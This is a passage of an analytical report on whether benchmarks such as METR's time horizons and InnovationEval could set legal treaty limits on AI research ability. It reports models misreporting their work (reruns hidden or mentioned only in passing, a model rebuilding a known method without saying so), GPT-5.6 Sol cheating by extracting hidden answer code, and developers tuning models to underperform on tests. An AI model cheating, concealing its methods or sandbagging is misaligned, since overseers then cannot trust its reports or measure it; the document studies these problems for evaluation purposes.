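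Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the later model is much better at this kind of work, but weaker evidence of how much better. Mythos Preview's 52 is thirteen times the human's 4, but counted in doublings, the model's total of about 5.7 is just under three times the human's 2. The test does not show which scale better reflects research ability. The human figure also covers only eight hours, so it does not indicate what a person could do in a week.

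Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. If the starting code wastes nine-tenths of its time on one careless step, removing that step makes it ten times faster. The same skill applied to code that an expert had already tuned might make it only a few percent faster. States could still set a threshold at a 4-times speed-up on this code, with Opus 4 below it and Mythos Preview above it, but the threshold would only separate models by how well they can speed up this one program.

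Another of Anthropic's experiments gave the agents more freedom over their method. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers, and the score is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

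If the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80 percent, a result of 70 percent would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which limited its practical use.

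Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

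These were moments when the person was already known to have gone wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's move was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Both figures are useful for tracking progress, since the moments stay fixed. But as a legal test of whether a model has better judgement than a researcher, the method could give almost any result, depending on which moments the tester picks.

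### Tests of open-ended research

Much AI research has no metric to improve until someone decides what is worth measuring. Several groups have therefore tested whether models can carry out projects in which they must come up with the idea themselves or decide what would count as an answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI. The testers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

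GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to the full report by Owen (2026). Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Reaching these figures took a good deal of human judgement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain. But its method made training slower, and part of its score came from rerunning nearly identical training runs, which makes a good result by chance more likely. Owen and Bye arrived at 15 percent by comparing results after similar amounts of time and leaving out the reruns. If a treaty had set its limit at 25 percent, these deductions would have determined whether Sol was prohibited, and its developer and rivals would have argued over them.

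The reruns also show why testers cannot accept a model's own report without checking it. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true average, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

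InnovationEval is demanding, perhaps too demanding to serve as a human baseline. SDPO is a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail. A typical researcher given 3,000 hours of chip time might also achieve 2 percent. The test shows that these models could not match a good human result on one problem, but it does not show that they are worse than the people a laboratory employs.

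Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without a fixed metric. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was how to control a chatbot's personality, and the other was how to detect when the data a certain type of model receives no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

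They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, although nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement about the research. In the personality project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

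Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. But Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the journal *Nature*, includes the reply that a scaffold with tighter controls would fix some of these failures.

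An alternative is to send AI-written papers to ordinary conference reviewers, who don't know who wrote them. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, did this with three papers, and one scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a poor measure of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one accepted.

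METR has added tasks that call for judgement to its own tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So models are improving at open-ended work too, though from a lower starting point, and a result from the summer may already be out of date.

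### What models do at work

The most direct way to check a test's validity is to see whether models that do well on it also do well in a real job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried this with Epoch AI's own work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded models on tasks such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, using the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff. The best two models averaged 65 percent.

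A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch AI's real tasks, Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A treaty that relied on the index would treat the two models alike, although Fable 5.2 is considerably better at this work. Epoch AI's tasks are mostly not AI research, and there are few of them, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

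OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring the relevant ability because it covers work that OpenAI's researchers handed to agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

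These rates are lower than the same models' benchmark results would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task models can reliably do are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

OpenAI's rates are also an imperfect measure of ability because they depend on which tasks employees give the agents. Suppose agents complete 80 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones. If 60 percent of the tasks they receive are easy, their overall rate is 60 percent. If employees come to trust the agents with harder work and the easy share falls to 30 percent, the rate drops to 45 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. A company under a treaty could deliberately lower its rate by giving its agents more hard tasks.

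### What a prohibition does to a test

Tests of AI were built to track progress or to advertise it, and using them to set a legal limit places different demands on them. One problem is saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that it can no longer measure further gains. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to saturation in two years on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real software bugs. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers, they went from about 20 percent to saturation in fifteen months. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty could easily take longer than that.

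A saturated benchmark can still support a legal threshold. If the states set the threshold at 60 percent, it doesn't matter that the benchmark can't distinguish between later models that score 95. Saturation is a problem when the states want a threshold above what any current model can do, because a benchmark has limited room above current scores and some of that room is unreachable. Anthropic notes that benchmarks often saturate below 100 percent because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable. If 8 tasks in 100 are faulty in this way, a perfect model scores 92, so no model would be covered by a treaty that prohibits those scoring above 95.

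Faulty tasks seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and could verify one. It judged three flawed, and the other four provided too little information to judge.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model saw the tasks or their solutions during training, so its score partly reflects memory. According to Epoch AI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

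InnovationEval became contaminated before Epoch AI had finished writing it up, because newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and it searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Under a treaty, that score would have counted as evidence that Astra could invent new methods. Astra still did not match the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper's text. These models evidently had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

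Testers can avoid contamination with secret or freshly written tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues did with unpublished papers. But each paper works only until its authors publish it, so a treaty body would need a steady supply. Because the papers would differ in difficulty, changing them to prevent contamination would make it harder to show that the test treats developers equally. A model that got an easy question in March could be prohibited while an equally able one that got a hard question in June remained legal.

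A subtler bias comes from automatic scoring. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmark designers also prefer these tasks because they are easy to check. Scores on such benchmarks can therefore rise quickly while performance on work that is hard to check rises more slowly, even if no developer has trained on the benchmark itself.

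Developers may also train for the test, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high-school student to the SAT. Until now, developers have been tempted to aim for high scores because a high score helps sell a model. A prohibition would reverse that incentive, since developers who might lose a model for scoring too well would have a strong reason to keep benchmark tasks out of its training data. Contamination might therefore become less of a problem than it is today.

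Developers would instead train their models to do worse on the test. Suppose that a treaty prohibits models that solve at least 60 of 100 tasks, and that 25 of the tasks involve making programs run faster. A developer whose model solves 68 could fine-tune it to do badly at speeding up programs, so that it fails 10 more of those tasks. The model would then score 58 and be legal, but it would be as good as before at everything else. Its lower score would reflect a real loss of ability on the tested tasks. But the states wanted to prohibit a general ability to do AI research, and the developer would have removed only a part of it that the test happened to measure.

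A larger and more varied set of tasks makes this harder, as does secrecy. Removing a model's general ability to do AI research, while keeping the coding skill that customers pay for, would be much more difficult than removing one speciality. Whether it is possible probably depends on how much the two abilities overlap, and judging by the research-engineering benchmarks, they overlap a lot.

### The same model on both sides of the line

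GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a decision to prohibit a model can depend on the test used. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol had trained a smaller model, Luna, in the final stage of Luna's development. After a short prompt, Sol found suitable settings, selected chips and ran the training script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol also scored 16.2 points above its predecessor on an internal OpenAI benchmark of recursive self-improvement.

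The same model reached 15 percent of SDPO's gain in InnovationEval and made most of the familiar mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it a research question. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places it below OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the lower of the company's two levels. A treaty could prohibit Sol because it can train another model with little help, or permit it because it cannot do original research, and either decision would be based on a fair description of what Sol can do.

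One possible explanation for the gap is the length of the work. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it gets all of them right only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), so a model that looks excellent on short tasks would fail most long projects. If this explanation is right, the two kinds of test measure the same ability on tasks of different lengths, and a small rise in reliability would close most of the gap. At 99 percent per step, the model would complete the project 82 percent of the time.

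But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied recovered from errors and completed long chains of engineering work. They failed because they chose poor experiments and stuck with them, and greater reliability at each step would only have helped them produce a poor paper sooner. Short tasks don't test for this weakness, because the person who writes the task has already decided what is worth doing.

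How much each kind of test matters depends on how much AI research needs the ability it measures, and people disagree about this. Anthropic argues that most progress comes incrementally, as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a model that excels at well-specified experiments can speed up research a great deal without having an original idea, and a treaty that relied on a test of originality would allow it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Their results show that agents can't yet do all of AI research, but a state worried about acceleration needs to know how much agents can speed it up.

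The best evidence on acceleration favours Anthropic's side of this dispute. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for an assessment in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. At the time, the models outsiders could test were still failing at open-ended research.

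The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a treaty that waited for models to produce publishable research would begin to apply well after the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

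### Could a bundle of tests do better?

Instead of relying on one test, states could combine tests of engineering, experimental work, judgement and original research, perhaps using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks to make sure that nothing important was missing. Developers would find it harder to train a model to avoid high scores on the whole set than on a single benchmark, and the saturation of one test would matter less.

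The states would then need a rule for turning many scores into one verdict, and the choice of rule can matter more than the scores. If a model is prohibited only when it passes every test, a developer can stay legal by keeping it weak at one of them. Prohibiting any model that passes at least one test would cover far more models, already including Claude Mythos Preview, which is far beyond the human level at speeding up training code. But it would also make wrong flags more likely. If each of sixty tests had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a model, the chance of at least one wrong flag would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent.

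An average avoids both extremes but requires a choice of weights. A model that scores 95 on engineering and 10 on judgement averages 52.5 with equal weights and 78 if engineering counts for four-fifths. With a threshold of 60, the treaty would prohibit the model under the second weighting but not the first.

A principled way to choose the weights is to base them on how much of a laboratory's time each activity takes. By the same arithmetic as for the rich and the poor laboratory, a model that makes only engineering ten times faster speeds up research about 2.7 times if engineering takes 70 percent of the time, and about 6.9 times if it takes 95 percent. Weighting by time ties the bundle to the acceleration that states fear. But the shares have to come from the developers' own records, they differ between laboratories, and they change as models take over more of the work. States would therefore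 have to inspect companies to set the weights, even if they chose a list of tasks to avoid such inspections.

Cost is a fairly small obstacle to testing the parts of AI research that a computer can grade. The OpenRSI Index, a new benchmark still in preview, has agents try to improve real model-development projects and scores them against the human method they started from. Its largest sample task uses 20,864 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each run. At an assumed $2 an hour, a run costs about $42,000, which is negligible beside the cost of a frontier model. Tasks of this size are much closer to real work than a half-day coding problem, although somebody has still chosen the project and the measure of success.

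A bundle of tests would cover judgement and originality least. To evaluate two papers, Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had already spent months on each question and could spend days grading. A treaty body could pay for more of this work, but it would have to ask specialists, many of them employed by the companies or countries under test, to decide whether research was good. Reviewers often disagree about the quality of research even when nothing is at stake.

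Using the tests in stages might be more workable. Automatically graded tasks would identify models with strong enough engineering skills, and a panel would then examine how those models handle open-ended projects. This would avoid the expense of panel reviews for small and specialised models. However, today's leading models, which are the ones the treaty is about, would all go to the panel, so its judgement would determine which of them were prohibited.

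## A worked example: the time horizon as a legal line

In May 2026, the online post proposed replacing OpenAI's threshold with one based on METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Developers would halt once an independent body found that a model's horizon had passed two months. The post chose two months on the assumption that a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts. It acknowledged that the figure was somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive.

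This is a better starting point for a treaty than most of the company wordings. It sets one number for one quantity, METR publishes its analysis code and data, and people who have never trained a model know roughly what two months of work is. It is also concrete enough to check against real measurements. Judging by those measurements, states probably could not yet tell which side of the line a model was on.

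### How METR computes a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people take 4 hours and 16 hours, the task counts as 8 hours long (√(4 × 16)) instead of 10.

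Next, a model attempts each task several times in a scaffold, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure, regardless of how long the model takes. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a model with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

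Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent, whatever the value of β. METR writes the same curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length reduces the odds of success by the same factor.

Suppose a model passes 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds are 16 times worse on tasks that are 16 times longer, so β is 1. The odds are even at 8 hours, which is the model's horizon.

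But if the test has only five 32-hour tasks, 20 percent means that the model passed one of them. If it had passed two, the odds on the long tasks would have been 2 to 3, and the shallower curve through the two points would have crossed 50 percent at about 17 hours, doubling the horizon. A single task matters less in METR's real calculations, which use the whole suite, but only five of the 228 tasks in the suite it used in early 2026 took people 16 hours or more.

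### Two months of what?

The two months in the post could mean working time or calendar time. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, which makes two months 334 hours. Two calendar months contain about 1,460 hours, more than four times as many. A model's horizon has to double 2.1 times to get from the first figure to the second.

The post's comparison with a researcher writing a paper suggests working time. But the post also estimated that the world had about two years to prepare, with horizons doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, starting from 16 hours, roughly the longest horizon at the time, models would reach 334 hours in about 15 months and 1,460 hours in about 23, so the forecast fits calendar time better.

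In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's measurements that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continues from a horizon of 40 hours, models will reach 334 hours in about 11 months and 1,460 hours in about 19. The prohibition would begin in late 2027 under the 334-hour reading and in mid-2028 under the 1,460-hour reading.

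States could settle this with one sentence in the treaty. The uncertainty in the measurements is much harder to remove.

### An interval nearly a year wide

METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. That is 353 days of progress at METR's trend at the time, a doubling about every 131 days, and still nearly ten months at the newer rate. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

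An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an even wider interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few long tasks and the human completion times for many of them were guesses.

A treaty that relies on such estimates needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose a future test measures models near the 334-hour line with the same proportional precision as the Mythos estimate. If the treaty prohibited a model once the top of its interval passed the line, the prohibition would begin at a best estimate of about 97 hours. If it required the bottom of the interval to pass the line, the prohibition would begin at about 629 hours. The choice between these rules moves the prohibition by the same 2.7 doublings and depends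 on whether states think a false pass or a false alarm does more harm.

Even these intervals don't account for some of the decisions testers have to make. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it had cheated.

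| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval | Estimate as a share of 334 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3 percent |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 21 percent |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – | More than 81 percent |

Under the usual method, Sol is far below the line. If cheating counts as success, Sol might be above it. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from far below the line to far above it under either definition of two months.

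METR's usual method seems reasonable to me, since an answer obtained by cheating is no evidence that a model can do the work. But it isn't evidence that the model can't, either, and under this method a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was probably the right decision, but a treaty body that did the same would be replacing the time horizon with its own judgement.

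### Errors in the human times

A time horizon can be only as accurate as the human times it is based on. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. When no person has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 percent of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid human times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the newer suite are estimates.

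These errors inflate the horizons of the best models rather than cancelling out, because the tasks that look longest in a noisy list are often ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR calculates that correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, but it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction.

Leaving out failed attempts creates an error in the other direction. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR excludes such attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included them and found that this raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

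The time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hires. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench tasks, which shortens the human times and therefore the horizons. A treaty would have to specify people working without AI, as the post did, or else the measured time for the same task would fall every year as AI tools improved. But programmers who still work without AI are becoming rare, and those who have to give it up for a test may be slower than they once were.

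### Errors from the method

A model's measured time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve fitted to the original results had to be shallow to account for occasional failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Under a treaty, a developer whose model was just over the line could therefore make it legal by fixing careless mistakes. Using the same steepness for all models reduces this problem, and METR found that this also best predicted results on unseen tasks.

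Another of METR's checks shows that a few tasks can substantially change a model's horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, to just over 7 hours. Almost all of the drop came from losing the model's high scores on a few RE-Bench problems. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent. METR could simply publish new figures, but under a treaty a developer might already have destroyed a model that the correction would have made legal.

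The trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error that doubles every horizon raises the whole trend line without making it steeper. METR considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the exact horizon of any particular model. For a legal line, the exact horizon matters more, because applying the treaty means deciding whether a particular model is above 334 hours.

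States could avoid some of these errors by comparing models with each other. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. A treaty could prohibit any model whose horizon is, say, more than five times that of a named older model on the same tasks. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, both horizons would double and the ratio would stay the same. But the attraction of a limit in months was that people could use it to judge how much ability is dangerous, and a multiple of an older model's horizon gives them little help with that.

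The trend may not continue up to the line. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours, the maximum in METR's suite, would follow the existing pattern. The estimate that models will reach 334 hours in 11 months depends on that assumption.

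### What a two-month test would need

A test built for this line could be simpler than METR's. METR needs a curve because it measures models of very different abilities, but treaty testers would only have to check whether a model passes more than half of a set of tasks that each take people about 334 hours. They could ignore short tasks, which would remove the problem with careless mistakes.

They would still need many tasks. With 30 tasks, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 32 to 68 percent. If β is 1, as in the earlier example, the model's horizon could then be from about half the line to about twice it. With 120 tasks, the margin is 9 points and the horizon is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, a difference of 3.6 months of progress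 at the current rate. A smaller β would make the range wider.

Running the model more times on the same tasks helps much less. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed another third, so a tenth attempt at one of those tasks adds almost no information.

People would also have to do the tasks. METR typically has about four people attempt each one. For 120 tasks of 334 hours, that is about 160,000 hours, or 80 years of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $16 million, and more if many people failed and needed replacing. States could easily afford this, but it would be harder to find 480 skilled people willing to spend two months on a test without using AI.

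Somebody would also have to write 120 two-month projects and keep them secret. Tasks can go out of date quickly. METR (2026) released an enlarged suite at the end of January, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. A test aimed at 334 hours would last longer, because current models are well below that. But if writing the tasks and timing them took a year, models might reach the line before the test was ready.

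Some states may want a higher standard of reliability, on the grounds that a model that fails half its projects can hardly do research by itself. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 in 100 of them faulty. At 334 hours per task, timing humans on them would alone cost about $40 million. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99 percent. The higher standard would also apply much later. With β at 1, a model that succeeds 99 percent of the time on two-month tasks has a 50 percent horizon 99 times as long, or more than 16 years of work.

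Spending money can't settle what counts as a two-month task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Most real projects that take months involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. METR gives the example of a three-year horizon, which could mean that a model can do a three-year project with a manager's feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that would distinguish between the two.

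This problem is worse because the two-month line was meant to represent writing a NeurIPS paper. A researcher writing one usually has colleagues and a supervisor, and no program can grade the result. Two-month tasks that a program can grade would mostly be large software projects, and models do much better on those than on other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. According to Naam's figures, as Faisal reports them, the horizon for 80 percent success on real work inside AI companies was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The treaty could easily prohibit a model that can rebuild a large program but can't write a NeurIPS paper.

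### What METR measures instead

METR has begun to look for other measures, including tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, these include designing new tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people at the scoring. There are few such tasks so far, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

Another approach measures how much a model helps a person. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

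This test has several advantages for a treaty. It takes days instead of months, doesn't require estimates of task length, and comes closer to measuring the acceleration that states fear. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups could differ in skill only by chance. But the test covers a single task, and it measures active human time, so it would miss much of the delay at a laboratory where researchers mostly wait for chips. The result is also relative to Opus 4.6. If three successive models each made people 1.8 times as fast as the one before, the last would make them 5.8 times as fast as the original model did, provided the gains multiply and the script still has that much room for improvement.

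METR's assessment of Anthropic looks at the company's actual progress instead of using an artificial task, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to keep it from competitors. If a treaty had set its limit at a doubling of the pace of progress, METR's best estimate would have put Anthropic at that limit.

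## When a test understates what a model can do

A model's result on any of these tests depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, for example by giving it clearer prompts, better tools or more time. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they obtain and the best the same model could give at that time. This gap can be very large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot.

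### What success and failure prove

Failing a test is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the tester may have given it a confusing prompt, poor tools or too little time. Passing is good evidence that the model has the ability, as long as it didn't cheat or remember the answers.

A treaty body could prohibit a model because it succeeded on the tests. To certify that a model is below the treaty's threshold, the body would have to conclude from the model's failures that better testers would not have got it to succeed. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, and the treaty would depend heavily on them because every legal model would need such a certificate. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so the only error it can cause is passing a model that should be prohibited.

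Repeating a test doesn't stop it from understating what a model can do. If a model fails a task 60 times in a row, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its chance of success is below 5 percent, since a model with a 5 percent chance would fail all 60 attempts only 4.6 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). But this limit applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget they used.

Meta once treated low scores on some cybersecurity tests as proof that its model lacked dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent, according to Stein-Perlman (2025) in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

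### Prompts and scaffolds

Prompts are the easiest part of a test to change, but their effect is hard to isolate because every scaffold contains some. On METR's software tasks, some models' scores jump near the end of their computing budget, when the scaffold reminds them to submit a solution. Without the reminder, METR would presumably have recorded some of those attempts as failures. A prompt that works well for one model may also work badly for another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and found that prompts chosen for one model could leave another performing little better than chance.

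Critics of METR's time horizons have complained that METR mostly uses its own general-purpose scaffolds, while programmers use commercial ones that developers have tuned for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two directly. Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of resampled versions of the data, as one would expect if there were no difference. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent.

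In an earlier METR test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold but less than an hour in Codex, even though OpenAI had built the model for Codex. The two sets of tasks were not identical. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working. People using commercial scaffolds usually check in on the model, and in METR's tests GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

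The opposite happened on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research. The benchmark's team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent in the team's own scaffold and 78 percent in Claude Code. The Claude Code run cost $87, while each of the runs that scored 42 percent cost more than $150, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

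The older Opus 4.1, by contrast, did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42 percent there and 51 percent in the team's scaffold. Anyone who used only the team's scaffold would have concluded that Opus 4.1 was more capable than the newer model. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered stronger ones.

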